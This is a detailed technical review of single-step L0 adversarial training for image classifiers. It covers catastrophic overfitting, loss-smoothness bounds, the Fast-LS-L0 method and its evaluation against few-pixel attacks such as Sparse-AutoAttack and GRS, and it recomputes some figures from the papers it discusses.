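The one-step sAT network had no robustness left, and changing the architecture did not help. A small ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, ended at 0.8% and a small Swin Transformer at 0.1%.

The 20-step scores have since held up fairly well. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) retested both 20-step networks on 2,000 test images. The sAT network kept 35.2% accuracy under the attacks in Sparse-AutoAttack and 31.9% with the paper's own attack added. The sTRADES network kept 61.3% and 56.3%.

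### Swings instead of a sudden drop

Under L∞, the collapse is a single event. *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) shows a single-step run at 8/255 in which robust accuracy falls to zero within one epoch while the average size of per-image gradients explodes. Croce and Hein's SLIDE run under L1 also failed abruptly.

Zhong and colleagues saw no single moment of collapse under L0. They trained networks with one-step attacks that could change 20, 40 or 120 pixels, and all three networks failed. Clean accuracy swung sharply throughout the 100 epochs, even in the last quarter, when the learning rate was a hundredth of its starting value. Starting the attack from random noise, which delays the L∞ collapse, made no difference.

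The networks were also more accurate on the attacked training images than on the unaltered ones, so the perturbation was helping them. One possible reason is that the attack computes its step from the correct label. The perturbation then carries information about the label, which a network that sees one perturbation per image can learn to use. Zhong and colleagues instead reason from the swings that if small weight updates change accuracy this much, the loss must be a rough function of the weights.

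### Remedies from L∞ and L2 training

Zhong and colleagues tried eight existing remedies for catastrophic overfitting before looking for a new cause, and tuned each remedy with a search over its settings. The table gives accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack at 20 pixels.

| Method | Main idea | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ATTA | reuse perturbations from earlier epochs | 0.0% |
| GradAlign | penalise gradients that differ between nearby points | 0.0% |
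| FLC Pool | remove high frequencies when the network downsamples | 0.0% |
| N-LAP | perturb the weights layer by layer | 0.0% |
| N-AAER | penalise abnormal adversarial examples | 0.1% |
| Free-AT | use each backward pass for the attack and the weight update | 8.9% |
| Fast-BAT | treat attack and training as a two-level optimisation problem | 14.1% |
| NuAT | penalise changes in the network's output | 51.9% |

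Adding noise as in N-FGSM, the reliable remedy that needs the least compute under L∞, did no better. Before the attack step, the L0 version alters a random set of up to twice as many pixels as the attack may change. One-step sAT with this noise reached 0.3%.

NuAT is the exception. With a single attack step, it finished 10 points behind 20-step sTRADES but 16 points ahead of 20-step sAT. Its loss resembles that of TRADES in penalising a network for changing its output under attack. One-step sTRADES also kept some robustness, so the form of the training loss seems to matter a good deal.

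Not every kind of smoothing helped, though. GradAlign makes the loss smoother as a function of the image, and N-LAP's weight perturbations should favour flat regions of weight space, yet both ended with zero robust accuracy. GradAlign may act on too small a scale, as it probably did under L1.

### Is the perturbation the wrong size?

Under L∞, the collapse is closely tied to step size. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) grouped the CIFAR-10 training images by gradient size and trained on each group separately. As the attack step grew, training collapsed first on the groups with large gradients. Kim and colleagues had also found that shrinking the perturbation can expose a collapsed network's weakness.

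Zhong and colleagues ran the same check on their one-step sAT networks. They scaled the one-step perturbation δ, which had a budget of 20 pixels, by a factor α between 0 and 1 and measured accuracy on the images x + αδ.

| Test images | Trained with 20 pixels | Trained with 40 pixels | Trained with 120 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (unaltered) | 77.5% | 70.2% | 32.5% |
| α = 0.2 | 69.1% | 64.3% | 24.5% |
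| α = 0.4 | 80.4% | 79.8% | 41.5% |
| α = 0.6 | 88.0% | 87.4% | 65.2% |
| α = 0.8 | 90.2% | 89.6% | 72.8% |
| α = 1 (full perturbation) | 90.4% | 89.6% | 67.6% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When α is 0.4 or higher, the perturbation makes the images easier to classify. At α = 0.2, accuracy is six to eight points lower than on unaltered images, so scaling does uncover some mistakes, but Sparse-AutoAttack finds a successful perturbation for every image. Zhong and colleagues are more careful about this in their slides than in the paper, saying only that interpolation cannot "completely" find the successful examples.

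The test rules out only the possibility that all the changes were too large or too small by the same factor, whereas an attacker can choose each of the 60 colour values separately. A fuller test would hold the one-step attack's 20 pixels fixed and run a long attack on their colours alone. The problem would be the one-step attack's choice of colours if the long attack succeeded, and its choice of pixels if the long attack also failed.

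### Does the attack pick the wrong pixels?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes from the one-step attack's choice of pixels. They compared the perturbations that one-step Sparse-PGD and Sparse-AutoAttack produced for the same image, counting the pixels where the two differ and dividing by the budget. If both attacks change the same number of pixels, a ratio of 2 means that they have no pixel in common. The ratios were between about 1.75 and 2, so the attacks shared at most about a quarter of their pixels.

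Choosing pixels at random would give about the same ratio. Two random sets of 20 pixels out of 1,024 share 2% of their members on average, which gives a ratio of 1.98. For sets of 120 pixels, the overlap is about 12% and the ratio is 1.88. This suggests that the one-step attack picks the same pixels as Sparse-AutoAttack hardly more often than chance.

This comparison used 20-step sAT networks, which had not collapsed, so it shows how one-step attacks behave on a partly robust network but not what happened inside the failed runs. It also lacks a control. An image may have many sets of 20 pixels that fool the network, so two strong attacks could succeed with different sets. Running Sparse-AutoAttack twice with different random seeds would show how much overlap in pixels to expect.

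Single-step Sparse-PGD is likely to choose poor pixels because it starts from random scores and one step moves each score by only about 0.25 on average. Unless the initial scores are close together, the random starting values determine most of the pixels chosen.

### Why the gradient is a poor guide to pixels

More informative scores would help only if the gradient could tell which pixels matter, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a bound on how well it can. Let $m$ be the margin, the lead of the correct class over the best wrong one, and suppose the attack changes pixel $i$ by $v$. The true change in the margin then differs from the gradient's prediction by at most

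$$\Big|\,\Delta m - \sum_{c=1}^{3} w_{ic}\, v_c\,\Big| \ \le\ \tfrac{3}{2}\,\lambda_i$$

where $w$ is here the gradient of the margin and $\lambda_i$ measures how fast it changes as the colour of pixel $i$ changes. The 3 is the largest squared length that a change to one pixel can have, reached when all three colour values move by 1. The error does not shrink with the budget, because changing even one pixel is a big move.

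An L∞ perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 has a squared length of 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. Turning one black pixel white also gives a squared length of 3, so it moves the image about as far in Euclidean distance. An L0 attacker with a budget of 20 pixels can make 20 such changes.

The same paper tested the prediction by running a search attack on twelve CIFAR-10 networks, stopping it before its thousandth step, and comparing the predicted effect of adding each possible pixel with the true effect. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine published networks trained against L∞ or L2 attacks, −0.09 on an undefended network, −0.13 on 20-step sTRADES, and −0.29 on 20-step sAT. On the last two, which were trained against few-pixel attacks, the pixels with the largest predicted effects also tended to have the smallest real ones.

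This supports the diagnosis of Zhong and colleagues, but it suggests that the colours are part of the problem too. For a pixel chosen at random, the search could use either the extreme colour that the gradient favours or a random extreme colour. On the nine published networks, the gradient's colour led to an improvement 1.3 to 3 times as often as the random one. On sAT and sTRADES it did so only 0.84 to 0.90 times as often, so the gradient was again slightly worse than a random choice. These measurements come from multi-step networks partway through an attack, and the gradients of a collapsed one-step network could be better or worse.

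### What a larger training budget repairs

Multi-step L0 training works best when its attack may change six times as many pixels as the test attack. Zhong and colleagues asked whether the extra pixels compensate for the training attack's poor choice of pixels. They fixed the Sparse-AutoAttack budget at 20 pixels and measured what share of those pixels the training attack also changed. The share rose as the training budget went from 20 to 80 to 120 pixels, and reached about half on some images. Some of this rise is automatic, because a larger random set would also include more of the pixels that Sparse-AutoAttack changed. The paper describes the training attack as one-step in the text but as 20-step in the figure's caption.

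A larger pixel budget lets a single-step attack sometimes succeed by luck alone. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a toy example of an image with 1,024 pixels, 50 of them vulnerable, in which an attack succeeds once it has changed 10 vulnerable pixels. If the gradient carries no information, one draw of 20 pixels succeeds at most once in 70 million tries. Under the same model, a draw of 120 pixels contains about six vulnerable ones on average and reaches ten roughly once in twenty tries.

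Enlarging the training budget did not fix one-step sAT. Robust accuracy was 0.0% at every budget, and clean accuracy fell from 77.5% at 20 pixels to 70.2% at 40 and 32.5% at 120. The last figure may partly reflect training stopping at a low point, because clean accuracy was swinging throughout, but Zhong and colleagues report that training became less stable as the budget grew. A larger budget improves the choice of pixels but seems to make something else worse, and they looked for that problem in the shape of the loss.

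### How abruptly the training gradient can change

The loss in adversarial training is a maximum over perturbations, which can have kinks even when the loss for each perturbation is smooth. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) illustrated this in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* with a network that has one weight θ and one input, x = 1. Its loss is log(1 + exp(θx)), and the attacker may shift x by up to ε.

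The worst input is 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative, so the slope of the loss jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2 as θ passes through zero. At ε = 0.6 the slope goes from 0.2 to 0.8. At ε = 1.2 it goes from −0.1 to 1.1, so the loss is smallest at θ = 0, where the network ignores its input. The paper proves a similar result for linear classifiers in general, that the best adversarially trained classifier is constant once the budget is large enough.

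For neural networks, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues bounded the jump. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst perturbations of an image for two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂. Then

$$\lVert \nabla L(\theta_1) - \nabla L(\theta_2) \rVert \ \le\ L_{\theta\theta}\,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert + L_{\theta x}\,\lVert \delta_1 - \delta_2 \rVert$$

Here $L$ is the loss under attack, $L_{\theta\theta}$ measures how fast the training gradient changes with the weights, and $L_{\theta x}$ measures how fast it changes with the image. As the two sets of weights approach each other, the first term goes to zero. The second term may not, because a tiny weight update can change which perturbation is worst. The gradient can therefore jump, although the loss itself is continuous in the weights. The two perturbations are at most 2ε apart, so the original paper writes the second term as $2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$.

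How far the worst perturbation moves at such a switch depends on the threat model. The distances here assume that the loss is roughly linear in the image. Under L∞, a switch happens when the gradient of one colour value changes sign, and that value moves by 2 × 8/255, or about 0.063. Under L2, the worst perturbation turns smoothly with the gradient and does not jump. Under L1, one colour value can replace another at the edge of the budget, which moves the perturbation a Euclidean distance of up to √2, or about 1.4. Under L0, one pixel replaces another, which moves six colour values by up to 1 each, a distance of up to √6, or about 2.4.

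### The L0 version of the bound

Zhong and colleagues restate the bound with assumptions about the network's outputs instead of its loss, and their version has an extra term:

$$\lVert \nabla L(\theta_1) - \nabla L(\theta_2) \rVert \ \le\ L_{\theta\theta}\,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert + L_{\theta x}\,\lVert \delta_1 - \delta_2 \rVert + 4L_\theta$$

where $L_\theta$ limits how fast each output of the network changes with the weights. The argument is that the distance between δ₁ and δ₂ can be much larger under L0 than under the other norms, so the training gradient can change more abruptly.

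The extra term undermines this argument. The training gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted average of the output gradients, minus the gradient of the correct class's output. Each of these has a size of at most $L_\theta$, so the training gradient never exceeds $2L_\theta$, and two training gradients never differ by more than $4L_\theta$. The inequality therefore holds without its other two terms, whatever the distance between the perturbations. It even permits a jump in the gradient during ordinary training, where there is no attack and a smooth network has no kinks. The bound from 2020 has neither problem, so the comparison between norms has to rest on it.

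Both papers assume that the network is smooth, which rules out the usual ReLU activation. Zhong and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with softplus, a smooth substitute, and extended the bound to ReLU networks by adding two more constants.

### Recomputing the distances

To compare the threat models, Zhong and colleagues calculate the largest possible distance between two allowed perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image. They use typical training budgets of 360 colour values (120 pixels) for L0, 24 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞. Two perturbations can differ by at most 1 in any colour value, because every altered value stays between 0 and 1.

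For sums of absolute differences, the paper gives limits of 720 for L0, 24 for L1, 1 for L2 and 192.8 for L∞. Two of these are wrong. The L1 limit should be 48, because two perturbations with an L1 size of 24 each can lie that far apart, and the paper's own formula also gives 48 at that budget. A limit of 24 would be correct for the test budget of 12.

The L2 figure comes from a formula that puts the whole difference in a single value. This maximises the sum of squares, but the sum of absolute values is largest when the difference is spread evenly. For example, two L2 perturbations of length 0.5 in opposite directions, spread evenly over all 3,072 values, differ by about 0.018 in each value, for a total of √3072, or about 55.

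The table gives the corrected limits, along with those for L0 at smaller budgets.

| Budget | Sum of absolute differences, Zhong and colleagues | Sum of absolute differences, recomputed | Euclidean distance | Largest difference in one value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 120 pixels | 720 | 720 | 26.8 | 1 |
| L0, 20 pixels | – | 120 | 11.0 | 1 |
| L0, 1 pixel | – | 6 | 2.4 | 1 |
| L1, 24 | 24 | 48 | 6.9 | 1 |
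| L2, 0.5 | 1 | 55.4 | 1 | 1 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 192.8 | 192.8 | 3.5 | 0.063 |

The main claim holds for the 120-pixel budget, where L0 has the largest limit in both middle columns, almost four times the next largest. But L0, L1 and L2 are tied when distance is measured by the largest difference in a single value, which contradicts the paper's claim that the L0 limit is much larger under every distance measure.

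L0's lead also depends on the enlarged training budget. With 20 pixels, its summed limit is below that of L∞ and its Euclidean limit is only 1.6 times that of L1, yet one-step sAT still collapses. With one pixel, the L0 limit is smaller than the L1 and L∞ limits in both middle columns.

These limits apply to the distance between any two allowed perturbations, but the kinks depend on how far the worst perturbation moves when the weights change slightly. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues measured this for L∞ networks by shifting the weights slightly in opposite directions and comparing the perturbations that PGD then found. The two perturbations were nearly the same when the weights moved along a random direction, but much less alike along the direction in which the loss curves most, where robust error also rose steeply. The same experiment on L0 networks would test the roughness argument far more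 directly than the limits do.

### Measuring the loss surface

Another way to compare the threat models is by the curvature of the loss. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, measure curvature in the directions where it is sharpest. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues had already found that these eigenvalues grow with the perturbation budget in networks trained against L∞ attacks. The higher curvature did little damage there. Their proposed remedy, raising the budget gradually during training, improved a ResNet-18's accuracy under strong gradient attacks by about one to one and a half percentage points.

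Zhong and colleagues computed the ten largest eigenvalues for one-step L0 networks trained with budgets of 1, 20, 40 and 120 pixels, and the values again grew with the budget. Even the one-pixel network had larger eigenvalues than an L1, an L2 and an L∞ network. They also moved the weights a short way along the two most curved directions and plotted the loss.

A separate test compared two training gradients for each network, one computed on images from a one-step attack and the other on images from a long attack. If the one-step attack is a good substitute for the long one, the two gradients should be close.

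| Network | Training method | Loss on the plotted surface | Average distance between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 1 pixel | one-step sAT | roughly 20 to 60 | 15.8 |
| L1, 24 | Fast-EG-L1 | 1.4 to 2.2 | 0.00091 |
| L2, 0.5 | one-step PGD | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.00036 |
| L∞, 8/255 | GradAlign | 0.98 to 1.08 | 0.00067 |

The L0 distance is 17,000 to 44,000 times as large as the others, which is more than four orders of magnitude but not the five the paper mentions. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the long L0 attack had 10,000 steps and the others had 100, but that cannot account for a gap of this size.

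The distance between perturbations cannot explain the rough loss either. With a one-pixel budget, two L0 perturbations are at most 2.4 apart, compared with 6.9 for L1 and 3.5 for L∞. If distance determined roughness, the one-pixel network would have a smoother loss than the L1 and L∞ networks. Its loss was by far the roughest of the four, so the difference must come from the networks themselves.

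### Cause or effect?

The measurements compare a collapsed L0 network with three networks that had not collapsed. Two of those three were trained with Fast-EG-L1 and GradAlign, which are designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting (CO), and the third with one-step L2 training, which is stable at this budget. The L0 network was trained with plain one-step sAT, which has no such protection. Zhong and colleagues note that the L0 networks were "the only ones suffering from CO".

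A collapsed network would score badly on both measures under any threat model. Its training attack barely raises the loss, while a long attack raises it enormously, so the gradients on images from the two attacks must differ. The surface plots also suggest collapse. A network that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3, and the plotted loss of the L0 network was at least about ten times that. Multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies the eigenvalues by the same constant, which is why Liu, Salzmann and colleagues also reported theirs divided by the typical loss. Zhong and colleagues plot the raw values, so the scale of the loss may partly explain why the L0 network's eigenvalues are the largest.

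In L∞ training, large gradients can be both a symptom of collapse and a contributing cause. *Subspace Adversarial Training* reports that the gradients explode in size as the network collapses, and *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* reports that images with large gradients bring on the collapse sooner. A rough loss surface under L0 could likewise be both.

Two further measurements would help to separate them. The first would compare the collapsed L0 network with a collapsed L∞ network, such as one trained with plain FGSM at 8/255. If the two had similar eigenvalues and gradient distances, those values would reflect collapse in general and little that is specific to L0. The second would track the eigenvalues of an L0 run from the first epoch. If the roughness appeared before robustness was lost, it would be a more plausible cause.

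The experiments that change the training procedure are stronger evidence than these comparisons. Stopping the attack as soon as the network misclassifies the image prevents the collapse of 20-step sAT, but it also makes the training perturbations milder, which might be what helps. Without early stopping, the 20-step run diverged at a budget of 120 pixels, so Zhong and colleagues made the comparison at 40. NuAT and one-step sTRADES still use a one-step attack, which chooses pixels poorly, yet they keep 51.9% and 31.0% robust accuracy. Poor pixel choice alone is therefore not enough to make single-step L0 training collapse.

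## 2025–2026: smoothing the loss in single-step L0 training

With the same kind of one-step attack in training, sTRADES keeps some robustness and sAT keeps none, so the training loss was a natural thing to change. In their 2025 paper, Zhong and colleagues kept the one-step Sparse-PGD attack and added three existing techniques: random noise on the input, the TRADES loss, and soft labels from self-adaptive training. The combination, called Fast-LS-L0 (LS stands for loss smoothing), reached 63.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Sparse-AutoAttack at 20 pixels after 0.8 hours of training, compared with 65.5% after 5.4 hours for the best 20-step method in the paper.

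### The algorithm

Fast-LS-L0 keeps a target $t_i$ for every training image. The target is a list of class probabilities and starts as the ordinary label, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Each batch goes through these steps:

1. Change a random set of pixels in each image. On CIFAR-10 the set can include up to 240 of the 1,024 pixels, twice the training attack's budget of 120.
2. Run one step of Sparse-PGD from the noisy image, changing up to 120 pixels.
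3. Compute the network's class probabilities $p_i$ for the noisy image and $\tilde{p}_i$ for the attacked one.
4. In the second half of training, move the target a tenth of the way towards the prediction, so that $t_i$ becomes $0.9\,t_i + 0.1\,p_i$.
5. Set the image's weight $w_i$ to the largest entry of its target.
6. Update the network on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{CE}(t_i, p_i)\; +\; \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\tilde{p}_i)$$

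Here $m$ is the number of images in the batch, β is 6, and $\mathrm{CE}(t, p) = -\sum_c t_c \log p_c$ is the cross-entropy between target and prediction. KL again measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the first sum, evidently a misprint, because minimising that version would push predictions away from the targets.)

Each image appears once per epoch, and its target is updated about 50 times in a 100-epoch run. Suppose the network keeps assigning a probability of 0.6 to an image's correct class. The target for that class falls from 1 to 0.74 after ten updates and to about 0.60 by the end of training. The image's weight falls with it, so images that the network classifies with low confidence count for less.

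The KL term equals the cross-entropy between $p_i$ and $\tilde{p}_i$ minus a quantity that does not depend on $\tilde{p}_i$, so $p_i$ acts as a second kind of soft label. The term trains the network to give the attacked image the same probabilities as the noisy one, whatever the label is.

Zhong and colleagues tried two losses for the attack in step 2 to increase. The cross-entropy attack pushes the prediction away from the image's target. The KL attack pushes it away from the network's prediction for the unperturbed image and uses no label. One-step sTRADES takes 25% longer than one-step sAT when it uses the cross-entropy attack and 50% longer when it uses the KL attack. The 63.0% result comes from the cross-entropy attack.

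As written, the algorithm almost never computes the loss on unaltered images. The first loss term uses noisy images, and an attacked image can differ from its original in up to 360 pixels, more than a third of the total.

### Two propositions about smoothness

Zhong and colleagues argued that abrupt changes in the training loss as the weights move make the L0 collapse worse. They justify the new loss with two propositions, one about soft labels and one about mixing in the loss on unaltered images.

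The soft-label proposition concerns how fast the loss under attack, $L$, can change with the weights:

$$|L(\theta_1) - L(\theta_2)| \ \le\ 2L_\theta \Big(\sum_{c \in S} y_c\Big) \lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert$$

$y$ is the label, and $L_\theta$ again limits how fast each output of the network can change with the weights. $S$ is the set of classes whose probability rises when the weights change from θ₁ to θ₂. An ordinary label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the sum can reach 1. Because the probabilities add up to 1, they cannot all rise, so $S$ leaves out at least one class. A soft label gives every class a positive value, so the sum then stays below 1.

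The improvement is small in the worst case, because a bound on smoothness has to hold for every pair of weights, including pairs where $S$ leaves out only the class with the smallest share of the label. With ten classes that share is at most 0.1, so soft labels lower the constant by at most 10%, or 1% with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. By this measure, ordinary label smoothing, which gives every class a fixed minimum probability, should do at least as well as self-adaptive training on any image that the network classifies confidently.

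The other proposition concerns the trade-off loss, which mixes the two kinds of training example:

$$L_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,L$$

The paper sets α to 0.75. The loss on unaltered images involves no attack, so in a smooth network its gradient has no jumps, and only the attacked part contributes any. In the bound on how abruptly the training gradient can change, the part that does not vanish for tiny weight updates goes from $L_{\theta x}\lVert\delta_1-\delta_2\rVert + 4L_\theta$ to

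$$\alpha L_{\theta x}\lVert\delta_1-\delta_2\rVert + 2(1+\alpha)L_\theta$$

At α = 0.75 the first term shrinks by a quarter and the second by an eighth. Zhong and colleagues expect this to matter most under L0, where the two perturbations can lie furthest apart. But multiplying the whole loss by 0.75 would also shrink the jumps by a quarter, which is nearly the same as lowering the learning rate. If the trade-off loss helps, the smooth gradient from the unaltered images must do more than reduce the jumps.

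### What each part adds

The ablation uses one attack step throughout, with a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a test budget of 20 pixels. The numbers are accuracies under Sparse-AutoAttack.

| Training loss | No additions | Noise | Self-adaptive training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss (sAT) | 0.0% | 0.3% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Trade-off loss | 2.6% | 17.5% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| TRADES, cross-entropy attack | 31.0% | 46.9% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
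| TRADES, KL attack | 55.4% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

Mixing in unaltered images does little. The trade-off loss still collapses when used alone. It beats the plain loss by one point with self-adaptive training, but trails it by more than four with both additions. The experiment designed around the proposition about the trade-off loss therefore hardly supports it. TRADES also includes a loss on unaltered images, but its loss on attacked images uses the network's own prediction as the target instead of the label, which adds 28 points with the same attack.

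Self-adaptive training adds 28 to 30 points in every row except the last, where it adds four. Noise adds about 15 points to the trade-off loss and to TRADES with the cross-entropy attack. Once self-adaptive training is in place, noise adds only 1.6 points to the best recipe. Three runs of that recipe had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so the noise's contribution there is close to the smallest the experiment can detect.

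Switching from the cross-entropy attack to the KL attack raises plain one-step sTRADES by 24.4 points. Zhong and colleagues attribute the gain to better adversarial examples. Another possible explanation is that the cross-entropy attack leaks the label, as it may have done in the collapsed sAT networks, while the KL attack never uses the label. In the full recipe, the cross-entropy attack uses the softened target, which reveals less about the label, and the two attacks give results within half a point of each other. This is consistent with label leakage but doesn't establish it.

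### Testing the smoothness explanation

Ordinary label smoothing is the cleanest test of the soft-label proposition, but one-step training with it collapsed and scored 0.0%, even after a search over its settings. The proposition covers any soft label, so self-adaptive training must work because of how it produces its labels.

One candidate is the averaging over time. One-step L0 training without these additions fluctuates widely from epoch to epoch, and a target that averages many past predictions changes slowly. In the full recipe, keeping a 0.5 share of the old target at each update gave 55.4%, 0.7 gave 60.4% and the default 0.9 gave 63.0%. These settings average over roughly two, three and ten epochs. A lower share also makes the original label fade faster, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging. The starting epoch matters less. Turning on the soft labels at epoch 30,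 50 or 70 gave 60.2%, 63.0% and 62.8%.

Zhong and colleagues also compared their method with other ways of smoothing the loss. AdvLC, which penalises differences in the network's raw outputs, reached 59.6%, NuAT reached 51.9%, and MART, which treats misclassified images separately, reached 48.0%. Methods that tie the prediction on the attacked image to the prediction on the original do well as a group, while the two general-purpose smoothers, label smoothing and the trade-off loss, score close to zero.

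Measurements of the loss surface partly support the theory. Compared with one-step sAT, the TRADES loss gives much smaller Hessian eigenvalues, a sign of lower curvature. Self-adaptive training barely changes the eigenvalues but flattens the plotted surface. The plotted loss reaches around 60 for one-step sAT, 40 or 50 for one-step sTRADES, and around 15 for one-step sTRADES with self-adaptive training. The propositions predict these separate effects, but a bound that falls by at most 10% cannot explain a loss surface that is several times lower. The change must therefore come mostly from the different network that training produces.

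Smoothness also does not predict robustness. The two versions of one-step sTRADES have nearly identical eigenvalues, and the plotted surface is slightly higher for the KL attack, yet the KL version is 24 points more robust.

Averaging the weights over the course of training is another common way to reach a smoother solution. Adding it to Fast-LS-L0 lowered robust accuracy from 63.0% to 59.1%, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to over-smoothing. Under L∞, by contrast, Pan found that averaged weights stayed robust through a collapse. Pan reports that this effect disappears entirely unless the averaged network recomputes its batch normalisation statistics, which are specific to one set of weights. If the L0 experiment skipped this step, the drop in accuracy may have nothing to do with smoothing.

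Like Fast-LS-L0, Pan's single-step L∞ method also penalises differences between the network's outputs for a reference image and the attacked image. Pan's method always uses the unaltered image as the reference. With the attack's random starting point as the reference instead, the network learned to flatten the gradient that the attack follows, and robustness collapsed. Fast-LS-L0 uses a noisy image as its reference and does not collapse, so the L∞ result does not carry over directly. Training Fast-LS-L0 with the unaltered image as the reference would show whether the noise harms performance.

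### The larger training budget loses its importance

The other settings make little difference. A TRADES weight β of 3 does as well as 6 (63.0%), and a weight of 1 gives 58.7%.

| Pixels the training attack may change | 20 | 40 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step sTRADES (2024) | 34.0% | 39.7% | 61.7% |
| Fast-LS-L0 | 61.4% | 62.1% | 63.0% |

Multi-step L0 training depended heavily on the larger budget. With the new loss, training with a one-step attack on only 20 pixels comes within 1.6 points of the best result, and Zhong and colleagues saw no collapse at any of the three budgets. This weakens their explanation that the collapse comes from poor pixel choice, because such an attack can hardly choose its pixels well, yet it produces a network about as robust as 20-step sTRADES at its best setting. The noise may partly compensate, since at this budget it randomly alters up to 40 more pixels.

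### One step against twenty

The same additions also improve 20-step training, so the fair comparison for Fast-LS-L0 is with a 20-step method that also uses them. The table gives accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack. The German traffic sign images are shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels here, so these results are not comparable with the earlier ones on larger images.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | CIFAR-100, 10 pixels | ImageNet-100, 200 pixels | Traffic signs, 12 pixels |
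|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step sAT | 36.2% | 41.6% | 61.2% | 43.2% |
| 20-step sAT with additions | 61.0% | 52.8% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| 20-step sTRADES | 61.7% | 50.2% | 75.8% | 67.4% |
| 20-step sTRADES with additions | 65.5% | 55.3% | 77.8% | 75.2% |
| Fast-LS-L0, cross-entropy attack | 63.0% | 52.2% | 72.4% | 63.2% |
| Fast-LS-L0, KL attack | 62.6% | 52.3% | – | 67.8% |

On CIFAR-10, one-step training comes within 2.5 points of 20-step training, which is the figure given in the paper's summary. The gap to the best 20-step network is 3.0 points on CIFAR-100, 5.4 on ImageNet-100 and 9.8 on the traffic signs, even with the better of the two attacks. On ImageNet-100 the one-step network is also behind plain 20-step sTRADES. The additions help 20-step sAT most, which gains 25 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on the traffic signs.

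Training was much faster on every dataset. It took 44 hours instead of 360 on ImageNet-100, about an hour instead of nearly six on CIFAR-100, and seven minutes instead of 67 on the traffic signs. In practice, training on ImageNet-100 in under two days may matter more than the five points of robustness lost.

Accuracy on unaltered images is the less visible price.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | Traffic signs |
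|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step sTRADES | 89.8% | 70.9% | 84.8% | 97.8% |
| 20-step sTRADES with additions | 82.2% | 63.8% | 82.4% | 95.6% |
| Fast-LS-L0, cross-entropy attack | 82.5% | 65.3% | 82.4% | 97.8% |

On CIFAR-10, Fast-LS-L0 misclassifies 17.5% of unaltered images, compared with 10.2% for plain 20-step sTRADES, but its robust accuracy is 1.3 points higher and it trains about seven times faster. The 20-step network loses as much clean accuracy when it gets the same additions, so the single attack step does not explain the loss. The noise is a more likely cause, since it keeps nearly all unaltered images out of training, but Zhong and colleagues do not report clean accuracy for each addition separately.

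### How far to trust the scores

Gradient attacks barely work on the 20-step CIFAR-10 networks, so their scores depend almost entirely on Sparse-RS, the random search. Fast-LS-L0 seems to have less of this problem. Its accuracy is 65.4% under Sparse-RS and 67.2% and 67.7% under the two versions of Sparse-PGD, the gradient attack, a gap of about two points. The gap was 20 to 23 points for plain 20-step sTRADES, and the additions reduce it to between six and eight.

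The traffic-sign results are harder to trust. The one-step network with the cross-entropy attack has a robust accuracy of 75.2% under random search and 74.4% under each version of Sparse-PGD, but 63.2% under all of them together. Each attack must therefore miss many images that another one gets misclassified, and a further attack would probably lower the accuracy again. The 20-step networks keep 91% to 97% accuracy under Sparse-PGD, and only random search is effective against them. Some of the ten-point gap between one and twenty steps may come from differences in how hard the networks are to attack with gradients.

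A stronger few-pixel attack appeared in November 2026. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced Gradient-guided Random Search, or GRS, which replaces the three attacks in Sparse-AutoAttack with one:

1. Start from $k$ random pixels with random colours, and compute the gradient.
2. Pick some new pixels to add, at random but favouring those with the largest predicted effect, and pick as many current ones to drop, strongly favouring those that contribute least.
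3. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the sign of its gradient points to.
4. Keep the swap only if it really brings the network closer to a mistake. Otherwise undo it, and leave those pixels alone until another swap succeeds.
5. Repeat for up to 10,000 steps, swapping fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on.

The fourth step, the rule for accepting moves, matters most. Sparse-PGD accepts every move, even when the gradient is misleading. When GRS did the same, the 20-step sTRADES network kept 87.2% accuracy, compared with 58.0% under GRS's normal rule and 61.3% under Sparse-AutoAttack on the same 2,000 images. GRS fooled the network on 100 images that Sparse-AutoAttack missed, while Sparse-AutoAttack fooled it on 33 that GRS missed. GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while the three older attacks took 527 to 699 seconds when each ran on every image.

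Zhong and colleagues had released their earlier trained networks with their code, and the GRS tests included 20-step sAT and sTRADES but not Fast-LS-L0. The 63.0% robust accuracy of Fast-LS-L0 has therefore been measured only with the older attacks. Those attacks overestimated the robust accuracy of sTRADES by at least five points, twice the gap between Fast-LS-L0 and the best 20-step network, so a stronger attack could reverse the order of the two. Two 3×3 patches had also cut an sTRADES network's accuracy to 46.7%, and no comparable figure exists for Fast-LS-L0.

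GRS itself is of little use in one-step training, because its most important rule requires evaluating the loss again after each move. A 20-step training attack could use it.
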